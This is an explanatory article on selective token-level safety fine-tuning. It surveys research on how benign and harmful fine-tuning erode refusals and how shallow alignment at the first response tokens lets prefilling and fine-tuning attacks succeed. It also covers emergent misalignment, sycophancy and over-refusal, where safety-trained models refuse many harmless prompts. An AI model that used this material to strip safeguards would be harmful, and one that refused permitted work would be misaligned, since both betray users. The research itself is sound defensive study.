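# Selective Safety Fine-Tuning: Training on Chosen Tokens to Cut Harmful Outputs and Keep Models Useful

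## Fine-tuning, refusals and the loss on each token

Selective safety fine-tuning trains a language model with some parts of the training text counting for more than others, so that the model produces less harmful text and stays useful. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a new purpose, usually on example responses, and it ordinarily treats every token of every response alike. Selective methods instead leave certain tokens out, give them less weight, train the model to make them less likely, or keep the model's predictions at those points close to what they were before.

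The argument for selecting individual tokens is that a single response can contain both harmful and harmless text. For example, a response to someone who asks how to break into a house might include a polite greeting, an accurate account of how a pin-tumbler lock works, and advice on choosing a target. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) argues that updating a model equally on the harmful and harmless parts of a response is suboptimal. Dropping the whole response would remove the harmful advice but also lose the explanation of the lock.

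### Predicting the next token

A language model uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard notation. To generate text, the software picks the next token from the softmax distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

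Supervised fine-tuning uses a set of prompts, each paired with a target response, and adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more probable. The set can be small. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.

During this training, the model predicts each token of a response given the tokens that precede it in the dataset, a method called teacher forcing. For example, it predicts the fifth token given the first four in the dataset, even if it would have written different ones itself. Each token therefore has its own probability and loss, so training can treat tokens differently. Teacher forcing also means that the model trains only on beginnings that occur in the data. It learns to predict the tenth token of a harmful answer after nine harmful tokens, a position it would never reach if it refused at the first token.

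Many of the experiments use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer would turn its input h into W h, the adapted layer computes

W h + (α/r) · B A h

with W frozen and only the two thin matrices A and B in training. The number r sets how thin they are, and α scales the addition. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, r = 16 means about 131,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million. That makes training much cheaper, but it offers no particular protection against bad data: Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, used LoRA throughout their study of how fine-tuning damages safety.

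### How a model learns to refuse, and why customers retrain it

Developers train models to refuse by collecting harmful requests, pairing them with safe replies, and fine-tuning on the pairs with the same loss they would use for harmless questions. They commonly follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*). After a harmful request, the resulting safety-aligned model puts most of its probability on an opening such as "I cannot" and very little on "Sure".

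A model's refusals come from the same weights as the rest of its output, so there is no separate refusal module to lock. Fine-tuning changes those weights, which is how later training can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it.

Companies want to fine-tune anyway, because they have their own data and standards that a general model has not learned. Thinking Machines Lab sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), customers have used it for financial judgment, hardware design and specialised coding, among other things, on open-weight models with between 4 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Tinker customers write their own training loop and choose their own loss, so they decide whether to add any token-level safeguard.

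OpenAI, by contrast, closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new users on May 7, 2026, and its *Deprecations* page lists January 6, 2027 as the date from which even active customers can no longer start new jobs. These changes restrict fine-tuning through OpenAI but don't affect fine-tuning of open-weight models.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's other capabilities as well as its safety. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that Thomson Reuters tried fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning and saw its models improve on the target tasks while other capabilities deteriorated.

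### The loss and its weights

Write pₜ for the probability that the model gives to the t-th token of the target response, given the prompt and the earlier target tokens. The loss on that token is −log pₜ, with natural logarithms throughout. It is zero when the model is certain of the token and grows without limit as the probability falls. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average over all N response tokens. Selective training puts a weight wₜ in front of each one:

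L = −(1/N) · Σₜ wₜ · log pₜ

Setting every weight to 1 gives back ordinary fine-tuning.

If a model gives the four tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.25, their losses are 0.69, 2.30, 0.22 and 1.39, and the mean loss is 1.15. The second token accounts for half of the total.

Training also pushes hardest on the least likely token. The gradient of the loss with respect to a target token's own score is p − 1, so training pushes that score up with strength 1 − p. In the example, the four strengths are 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.75. This is a problem for safety because a safety-aligned model gives "Sure" a low probability after a harmful request. If the training data contain that opening, ordinary fine-tuning pushes hardest to raise its score.

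Some fine-tuning rules reduce the weight on unlikely tokens. One of them, DFT, sets each token's weight to its current probability, and *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside several relatives. Under DFT, the forces in the example become 0.25, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.19, so the second token goes from the strongest pull to the weakest. But these rules were built to improve accuracy in areas such as mathematics and medicine, and a token's low probability is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. Li, He and colleagues point out that an unlikely token may be noise or may be the new information that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. A safety method needs another signal to identify risky tokens.

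### Four things to do with a token

Suppose some such signal has picked out the second token, with its probability of 0.1. There are four basic options.

| Treatment | Term in the loss | Value in the example | Direct effect on the token's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on it | −log p | 2.30 | Up, with force 0.9 |
| Mask it | None | 0 | None |
| Penalise it | −log(1 − p) | 0.11 | Down, with force 0.1 |
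| Hold it near a reference model | KL divergence | 0 if the model still matches the reference | None at first, then back towards the reference |

Weighting a token's loss between 0 and 1 is a middle ground between training on the token fully and masking it. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) explains that training with weight w has the same gradient as training towards a mix of the data token, with weight w, and the model's current prediction, with weight 1 − w. At w = 0 the target is just the model's current prediction, so the token contributes no gradient.

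**Masking** a token removes its loss but keeps it in the input, so the model still uses it to predict later tokens. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) used masking for the much larger job of pretraining, feeding in the full sequence and dropping the loss on unwanted tokens. A masked token's probability can still change, because all the tokens share one set of weights and training on the others may raise or lower it.

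**Penalising** goes further by reversing the direct pull towards a training token. Li, He and colleagues prove that a weight of zero or more can shrink or enlarge that pull but can't reverse it. The usual penalty is unlikelihood, −log(1 − p), which Welleck and colleagues introduced to reduce repetition, not harm. In their model's most-probable-token continuations, 43% of the word sequences they counted were repeats, against 0.5% in human text.

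The unlikelihood penalty mirrors the ordinary loss. It lowers a token's score in proportion to the token's probability p, so the push is weak at 0.1 and strong at 0.9. Giving the ordinary loss a negative weight would instead push hardest on tokens that are already improbable, and the loss would have no lower bound. The unlikelihood penalty doesn't specify which token should replace the penalised one. It raises the alternatives in proportion to their existing probabilities, so if the runner-up is a synonym of the harmful word, the synonym becomes more likely.

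**Holding** a token near a reference model uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution over next tokens lies from another. For a reference distribution q and the trained model's distribution p, it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵥ q(v) · log( q(v) / p(v) )

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero only when the two agree everywhere. Say the reference is a frozen copy of the starting model, which gives the second token 0.1, and training on the neighbouring tokens has since pushed it up to 0.3. Counting everything else in the vocabulary as a single alternative, the divergence is 0.1 · log(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.7), or about 0.12. The force on the token's score is now 0.2 downwards, and it disappears once the probability is back at 0.1. Swapping p and q gives about 0.15 instead, so it matters which direction a method uses. Unlike a mask, this term resists the side effects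 of training on other tokens. It also preserves whatever the reference model does at that point, good or bad, which makes the choice of reference a large part of the method.

### What to divide by

Papers that mask tokens differ in how they average the loss, which is easy to miss when comparing them. With the second token masked, the remaining losses in the example add up to 2.30. Dividing by all four tokens gives 0.58, and dividing by the three unmasked tokens gives 0.77. Li, Liu and colleagues divide by the number of response tokens, including masked ones, while Lin and colleagues count only the unmasked tokens.

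Both versions update the model in the same direction, but with plain gradient descent the second takes steps a third longer. The gap grows with the share of tokens masked. Li, Liu and colleagues mask 10% of tokens, so dividing by only the kept tokens would make the steps 11% longer. Lin and colleagues kept 60% in their smaller model, which would make them 67% longer. Optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients by their recent size, which cancels most of a constant factor but not one that varies from batch to batch. They also don't restore the balance between the main loss and an added KL term or penalty. A method that masks heavily and divides by the total token count is to some extent also training more gently, which might preserve safety by itself. Masking the same number of random tokens is a fair control for that.

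A third convention averages the loss within each response before averaging across responses, as *VCORE* (2025) does. For safety data, the choice of averaging can matter more than the mask. If a batch contains a 10-token refusal and a 490-token answer, the refusal gets 2% of the weight in the loss when all tokens count equally, and 50% when both responses count equally. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) describes the same tension in a diffusion model, which generates by a different process. Long texts dominate under token averaging, and the model drifts towards brevity under the alternative.

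### Two different jobs

Researchers use these tools for two purposes, and results from one don't carry over automatically to the other.

One goal is to make a model safer than it was. *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) started from a dialogue model trained on Reddit conversations, where people often answer a toxic remark with another one, and used labelled examples of bad replies to train the model not to do the same. Masking alone can't do much here. If the model already tends to give a harmful reply, leaving that reply out of the loss doesn't change the tendency. Training also has to make the harmful reply less likely or teach a better one.

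The other job is keeping a safe model safe while it learns something else. Li, Liu and colleagues start with chat models that already refuse harmful requests and fine-tune them on 90,000 ordinary instruction examples mixed with 22,000 harmful ones. Masking makes sense here because the model has already learned to refuse, and the aim is to avoid overwriting that behavior. The natural baseline also changes, to the original model before fine-tuning. A successful method need only match that model on safety while beating it on the new task.

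Three measures recur in both kinds of work:

- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of harmful test prompts to which a judge, usually another model, rates the response as harmful. Lower is better.
- **Win rate** is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's, with 50% a tie. It means nothing without the name of the opponent. Li, Liu and colleagues compare against a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on all the data, so a safety win rate of 80% there shows a large gain over careless fine-tuning and doesn't reveal whether the model is as safe as it was at the start.
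- **Over-refusal** is refusing harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so a low ASR is only good news if over-refusal is low too.

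## What training on whole responses costs in safety and helpfulness

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less safe or less useful. A safe model trained on harmless data often starts to comply with harmful requests, and a model trained on refusals may start to refuse harmless requests or get worse at reasoning. Developers already address both problems by adding or removing whole responses, or by restricting which weights can change. A selective method is worth using only if it works better than these remedies.

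### Harmless data weakens refusals

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest numbers in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five ordinary datasets: Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (general instructions with answers), GSM8K (school maths problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Each run used only 1,600 examples, and they repeated every run with three random seeds. This produced 138 fine-tuned models, 18 by updating all the weights and the rest with LoRA. Each model then answered 288 harmful requests, and a judge model labelled the answers.

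Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests that a model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. They did 21 LoRA runs on each instruction dataset, across seven of the chat models. Refusal weakened in all 21 Alpaca runs, 18 Dolly runs and 15 Code-Alpaca runs. Compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 points after training on Alpaca or Dolly and by 15 after Code-Alpaca. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 34% to 59% after training on any of these three datasets.

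Fine-tuning on GSM8K or MedQA mostly did not cause this damage. But OLMo-2-13B's compliance with harmful requests rose by 23 to 35 points after GSM8K, so a narrow, task-style dataset lowers the risk without removing it. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, did more damage than LoRA, though the two used different learning rates. On the instruction datasets, Qwen3-8B complied with 23% to 34% of harmful requests after LoRA and 41% to 71% after full fine-tuning.

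The random seed also had a large effect on how often models complied with harmful requests. Runs that differed only in their seed ended a median of 5 percentage points apart, and as much as 26. After training on Code-Alpaca, Qwen3-14B complied with 10%, 13% or 36% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. An experiment with one run per method could therefore show a 20-point improvement that was due only to the seed.

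The fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues fitted simple linear classifiers to the original models' internal activations and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 models. At the last token before the answer begins, the gap between the two groups had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusal had weakened, against 87% in the others. This correlation doesn't establish that the shrinking gap causes the compliance. But Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded in *DataShield* that Llama-3-8B still detects harm after benign fine-tuning but has become more compliant in general. The gap shrinks at exactly the position where the model generates its first word, which is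 one reason to pay special attention to the opening tokens.

### Tracing the damage to particular examples

Some harmless examples damage safety far more than others. Earlier work found that fine-tuning on 100 carefully chosen harmless examples raised ASR above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) built on this finding by looking for such examples in Tulu 3, an open fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples.

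Their method computes each example's gradient, the change to the weights that training on it would produce, and compares it with the gradients of known unsafe responses. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3 examples whose gradients were most similar, named the remaining data SafeTulu, and trained several models on it. They tested the models with GCG, an attack that searches for text that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model likely to comply.

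For Qwen3 1.7B, ASR was 47.7% after training on everything and 37.0% after training on SafeTulu. Removing a random 20% gave 52.0%, and removing the 20% that a language model rated least safe gave 47.3%, so neither the smaller dataset nor the visible content of the examples explains the improvement. ASR also fell from 38% to 30% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 48% to 41% for Olmo 2 1B, while capabilities and over-refusal mostly changed little. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 11.7% to 7.0%, but random removal alone lowered it to 9.7%. All these figures compare filtered with unfiltered training, so they don't show how much of the damage from fine-tuning the filter prevented.

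Filtering out too much data can also make attacks more successful again. With Llama 3.2 1B, the attack success rate (ASR) fell steadily as Reddy and colleagues removed up to 20% of the data, but it was back up to 39% when they removed 40%. One plausible reason is that large cuts remove examples that support safety. Even the 20% cut removed 39% of the examples from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, including some plain refusals.

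The filter also disproportionately removed maths solutions in which the model's code crashed and the model then identified the error and continued. Reddy and colleagues regard this pattern as only suggestive. But if the crash is the harmful part, dropping the whole solution also discards a useful recovery.

Adding more ordinary data doesn't fully substitute for removing damaging examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) varied the share of damaging but harmless-looking examples in a fixed set of 1,000. At low shares, the other examples diluted their effect, but the attack success rate (ASR) rose as the share grew. A content audit flagged none of the damaging examples.

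### Safety training makes models refuse too much

Training on refusals creates the opposite problem. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tried to make two Llama models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that use role-play or similar tricks to get harmful answers. They sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and kept the prompts that sometimes drew a harmful one. They then paired each prompt with one of the model's own harmless responses and fine-tuned with LoRA on either the hardest half of the prompts or a random half.

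They also tested a standard remedy, which is to alternate the jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, each paired with a helpful answer. The results for the 8B model were:

| Training prompts | ASR on WildJailbreak | Refusal of jailbreak-shaped harmless prompts (two test sets) | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4%, 20.2% | 4.5% |
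| Plain harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4%, 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half of jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8%, 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random half of jailbreaks | 3.1% | 78.6%, 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, mixed 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0%, 51.2% | 14.3% |
| Random half, mixed 1:1 | 7.9% | 30.0%, 39.8% | 16.7% |

Training on jailbreaks alone cut ASR to 2–3%, but the model then refused about four in five harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks and a third of plain harmless ones. The control run on harmless prompts shows that LoRA training in general accounts for only a small part of this. Both effects were larger in the 3B model, where ASR fell from 20.1% to about 1% and the model refused 90–94% of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

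Mixing restored much of the lost helpfulness but raised ASR by 3 to 5 points on the 8B model. Even with mixing, models refused plain harmless prompts at least three times as often as the original. On WildGuardMix, a second jailbreak test, the random mixed version had an ASR of 4.4%, slightly worse than the original model's 3.2%.

Estimates of over-refusal can vary widely between laboratories. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Refusals rose from 1.6% to 36.4% after one published safety recipe, STAR-1, and to 41.2% after another, SafePath. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) applied the same two recipes to a 7B model from the same series and measured refusal rates of 2.4% and 0%, respectively. They trained with LoRA, which may explain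 some of the gap, and differences in how refusals were judged may explain more. An over-refusal rate from one paper is so dependent on these choices that it is a poor baseline for a method in another.

### The safety tax on reasoning

Safety training can also damage skills unrelated to refusing. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The study trained all the weights of s1.1-32B for five passes over 1,000 examples from one of two safety datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with short, fixed reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning written by another model.

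Training s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal cut its share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average accuracy on three maths and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The model it was built from scored 40.8%, so the safety training reversed more than the entire gain from reasoning training. SafeChain reduced accuracy less, to 56.3%, but left 30.8% of answers harmful. With another model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on the science test GPQA by 8 points, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

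*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of this loss comes from training a model on text unlike its own. The model put the reasoning and refusals in a safety dataset into its own words before being trained on them. Training on the original DirectRefusal dataset cut the average accuracy of s1.1-7B from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on the rewritten version cut it only to 48.7%, though the share of safe responses was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. Most of that drop in safety came from jailbreak prompts. But rewriting STAR-1, another safety dataset, raised accuracy only from 40.7% to 44.1%, so unfamiliar wording doesn't explain all of the loss.

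The rewriting should also help for a more general reason. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that a model forgets more when fine-tuning moves it further from the original model, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. Training on text that already has high probability under the model should require a smaller shift, and so cause less forgetting.

Lee and colleagues had the model write its own safety data. They told a frozen copy of the model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, collected the resulting reasoning and refusal, and kept the responses that a guardrail model labelled safe. They then trained the model on those responses, with the added instruction removed from the prompts, and on its own answers to harmless prompts. For Qwen3-4B, harmful responses on the HarmBench test fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, average reasoning accuracy rose from 74.5% to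 77.2%, and refusals on XSTest rose only from 0.8% to 2.8%. The drop in harmful responses may be somewhat overstated, because the same guardrail family, Llama Guard 3, filtered the training data and judged the test responses. By contrast, when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on safety data from a DeepSeek model of similar size, its reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points.

Training a model on its own responses isn't enough to prevent over-refusal. Gupta and colleagues also did this, and their model still refused most harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks until they added helpful answers to the training data. The harmless half of the data in *ThinkSafe* probably matters as much as the source of the refusals.

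### Remedies that don't select tokens

**Mixing** is the simplest remedy. Developers can add safety examples to the training data to preserve refusals, or harmless requests with helpful answers to limit over-refusal. The right amount is hard to find. *DataRx* (2026) added safety data to fine-tuning on GSM8K and found that lower ASR generally came with more refusals on XSTest. A small amount of data from one safety dataset, Aegis, worked well, but a larger amount sometimes raised ASR again.

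*Scaling Arabic Safety Alignment by Regime Discovery* reports 130 runs on five models. Training on refusals alone made the models refuse almost everything. With mixed training, they refused 90–93% of unsafe prompts and 14–23% of harmless ones, but only after careful tuning of the mixing ratio, example order and stopping point.

**Filtering** adds nothing, but it takes computing time and removes useful examples. Reddy and colleagues needed about an hour on eight H100 processors to score all of Tulu 3. *DataShield* instead measures how far each example pushes the model's activations from refusing towards complying, which requires a small set of harmful prompts paired with both harmful answers and refusals.

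**Limiting the weights** keeps all the data but restricts what training can change. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three reasoning models on DirectRefusal and compared full fine-tuning with LoRA. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and left their reasoning close to the original level. Even r = 1, the lowest possible rank, was enough. They argue that refusing requires a change in only one or a few directions, whereas full fine-tuning alters the weights in many directions and disturbs the reasoning.

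The results in *ThinkSafe* largely agree. LoRA protected reasoning but did little to stop the models from refusing harmless requests. DirectRefusal training with LoRA lowered Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning accuracy by less than one point and raised Qwen3-8B's by two points. But refusals on XSTest rose from 1.2% to 61.6% for the smaller model and from 0.4% to 37.6% for the larger one. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also report that LoRA doesn't effectively protect instruction following in ordinary instruction-tuned models.

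Limiting weight updates can also protect existing refusals, but mainly against accidental damage. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found that freezing certain layers preserved most refusals when 5% of a small dataset was harmful, but almost none when 35% was. In tests reported in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), SaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that steers updates away from directions important for safety, kept refusals intact when the training data was harmless. With 5% explicitly harmful data, its attack success rate (ASR) was still 84–88%, compared with 94–96% for ordinary LoRA.

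### A direct comparison

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, July 2025) compared several of these remedies. Its main experiment tried to teach Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice without making it behave badly on other subjects. The advice stands in for any behaviour that a developer wants in one setting only. Without a remedy, the bad behaviour spreads to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. To prevent this, the team limited themselves to about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

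Simply mixing in those examples didn't help and even made the model slightly worse on general questions. Giving them extra weight in the loss did help, but the model then learned the medical task less well. Safe LoRA, which projects the finished update onto directions associated with safety training, did worse than the other methods in their plots. The best trade-offs came from preference training, which uses pairs of good and bad answers, and from a KL penalty:

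L = L(task) + β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

p is the model in training, p₀ is the original model, and the penalty applies only to the 300 safe examples. A larger β keeps the model's predictions on those examples closer to the original model's.

The KL penalty and mixing use the same examples differently. Mixing trains the model to reproduce the words of 300 answers, which it can do while changing its behaviour everywhere else. The penalty discourages changes to the model's whole distribution over next tokens at each position, so the model has much more to match. Mixing did better with a larger and more varied safety dataset, so better data narrows the difference. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) later reused the penalty with 1,000 neutral examples, averaging it over all the response tokens. A natural refinement would be to apply the penalty only to certain tokens.

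A second experiment supports the KL penalty less firmly. Azarbal and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-2b-it on maths problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right, and it learned to agree with wrong answers too. The most favourable result came from gradient projection, which removes the part of each update that points along the gradient of the safe examples. The KL penalty also looked promising, but with six seeds the uncertainty was large. The choice of safe examples also mattered, since examples that corrected wrong claims about capital cities didn't stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers to the maths problems it had trained on.

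Every method in the comparison traded safety against task performance, though the better ones produced safer models at the same level of performance.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Some over-refusal is probably unavoidable, because certain harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones, and a model that can't tell them apart has to make mistakes in one direction or the other. Results from Cao and colleagues' classifiers suggest how hard the distinction is. On requests from sources the classifiers had not been fitted on, they ranked a harmful request above an ordinary harmless one 83% to 96% of the time, even in the original models. That fell to 67% to 93% when the harmless prompts were written to look harmful. A classifier trained on such prompts might do better, so these figures don't set a hard limit.

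*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) also found that every training method it tested had a drawback. A model trained with ORPO, a preference-based method, refused 31.6% of XSTest prompts, while methods that had the model reason about safety before answering required more computation per answer.

The evidence that the training method affects the trade-off is strongest for reasoning. Training s1.1-7B on the same set of harmful prompts lowered its accuracy by 39 points with the original refusals and by 9 points with rewritten ones. LoRA removed most of the loss without any change to the data. These differences show that safety training doesn't have to reduce accuracy by a fixed amount. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which also trains a model on its own outputs, reports an ASR of zero on AdvBench for three models, with less over-refusal than other training methods. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends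 measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must worsen the other.

Both answers can be right, because a better method can improve the trade-off without eliminating it. That makes single results hard to interpret. In the table above, mixing with the hardest jailbreaks gave an ASR of 5.1% and refusals of 49.0% on the first set of harmless prompts, while mixing with random ones gave 7.9% and 30.0%. Neither is better on both measures, and changing the mixing ratio might make one produce the other's results. Likewise, if a token-level method reports lower ASR and slightly more over-refusal, a change of ratio in whole-response training might achieve the same thing. To show a real advantage, the token-level method has to beat whole-response training across a range of settings.

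## Selecting by position: the first tokens of a response

The simplest way to choose tokens is to count from the start of the response. A developer treats the first few tokens of every response differently from the rest, and needs no classifier to read the text. The idea comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024). In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they found that safety training changes how a model begins its answers far more than how it continues them, which they call shallow safety alignment.

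### How far safety training reaches into a response

Qi and colleagues compared two safety-aligned models, one from the Llama 2 family and one from the Gemma family, with their base models, which had no safety training. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI test set. They then fed these answers to both models in each pair and computed the KL divergence between their next-token predictions at every position. The value for the tenth token, for example, measures how much the two models' predictions for that token differ after the same first nine tokens of a harmful answer.

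The divergence between the aligned model and its base model was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. So the two models differ mainly in whether they start a harmful answer, and they continue one in much the same way once it has begun.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96.1% of the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma model began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable". To test the effect of the opening alone, Qi and colleagues made the base models start their responses with one. The Llama base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its response had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, because their training text contains many examples of people declining to do something and then not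 doing it. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect just by making a few opening words likely. Attacks that insert harmful words at the start of a response or partway through a refusal exploit the same tendency to continue the existing text.

### What fine-tuning does to the opening

Qi and colleagues next fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The loss was highest on the first few tokens, where the model predicted a refusal but the training data had a harmful answer. The gradients were also largest at those positions, and after a few updates the model's predictions had changed most there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

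Harmless data produced a similar pattern because the model also gives low probability to the first tokens of these examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat usually begins its answers to ordinary questions with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas most datasets go straight to the answer. When the team fine-tuned the model on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, ASR reached 22.1% after 10 updates and only 25.5% after more than 600. On SQL Create Context, which turns questions into database queries, ASR was 13.6% after 10 updates and 14.9% at the end.

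Qi and colleagues hypothesize that these large early corrections also affect the refusal openings, which occupy the same positions. The timing fits this hypothesis, but it also fits the simpler explanation that training starts too abruptly, which has some support from their own control runs.

### Holding the opening near the original model

If fine-tuning breaks safety by changing the first few tokens, a developer can try to hold those tokens in place and let the rest move. Write pₜ for the trained model's probability of the t-th target token, as before, and qₜ for the probability that the original aligned model gives it. The loss that Qi and colleagues propose, summed over the tokens of a response, is

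L = Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log( 1 + (qₜ/pₜ)^βₜ )

where βₜ is a strength that the developer sets for each position.

The gradient shows what this does. Ordinary loss, −log pₜ, falls at a rate of 1 as log pₜ rises. The new loss falls at a rate of

wₜ = 2 / ( 1 + (pₜ/qₜ)^βₜ )

so it acts like ordinary fine-tuning with a weight on each token, and the weight changes as the model changes. At the start pₜ equals qₜ, the weight is 1, and the update is exactly the ordinary one. As the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model, the weight falls towards 0. If the token becomes less likely, the weight rises towards 2.

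Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for everything after. The weights then work out as follows:

| Change in the token's probability | Token 1 (β = 0.5) | Tokens 2–5 (β = 2) | Token 6 onwards (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times as likely | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 100 times as likely | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.77 |

Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 after a harmful request. If "Sure" is the first target token, its weight stays above a tenth until its probability reaches about 0.36. For a token at the second to fifth positions that also starts at 0.001, the weight falls to a tenth when the probability reaches about 0.004. The first token can therefore still change a good deal, which leaves room for tasks whose answers begin differently, but the next four tokens are tightly constrained. From the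 sixth token on, training is close to ordinary.

As βₜ approaches zero, the loss becomes the ordinary loss plus a constant. When βₜ is very large, the loss approaches twice the amount by which log pₜ has fallen below log qₜ, or zero if it hasn't fallen. Qi and colleagues prove that this limiting loss reaches its minimum only when the trained and original models agree exactly. But the proof assumes that every token in the vocabulary can follow each context in the data, and a real dataset usually has one continuation per context.

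Because the weight is never negative, this loss can slow the rise in a token's probability but can't reverse it, whereas a KL penalty would. If training on other tokens raises the probability of "Sure", the term for "Sure" only stops adding to the increase.

There is still a close link to KL penalties, which Qi and colleagues show by deriving the loss from reinforcement learning:

1. Start with an objective that rewards the model for good tokens and subtracts βₜ times its KL divergence from the original model at each position.
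2. The best model under that objective takes the original probability of each token, multiplies it by exp(V/βₜ), where V is the value of choosing that token, and rescales. Turned around, V equals βₜ · log(pₜ/qₜ) plus a constant.
3. Assume that the token in the training data beats an average token from the original model, with a probability given by a logistic function of the difference in value.
4. Drop a KL term that can't be negative. What remains is a lower bound on the objective in step 3, and maximising it is the same as minimising the loss above, apart from the factor of 2.

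### Does the hold work?

The weights all start at 1, so the first few updates could do damage before the weights change. Qi and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10 updates, a standard technique called warm-up. Their control runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat separate the effect of warm-up from that of the new loss. The table gives ASR, with task performance in brackets. Performance means accuracy for GSM8K and word overlap with a reference answer for the other two tasks.

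| Training data | Original model | Ordinary | Ordinary, warm-up | Constrained, warm-up | β = 2 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 89.4% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| 100 "obedient agent" examples | 0% | 79.5% | 44.8% | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| Samsum | 1.5% (25.5) | 23.4% (51.7) | 3.8% (51.9) | 3.2% (50.1) | 2.4% (42.5) |
| SQL Create Context | 1.5% (14.9) | 15.4% (99.1) | 3.3% (99.1) | 3.2% (98.5) | 2.6% (92.6) |
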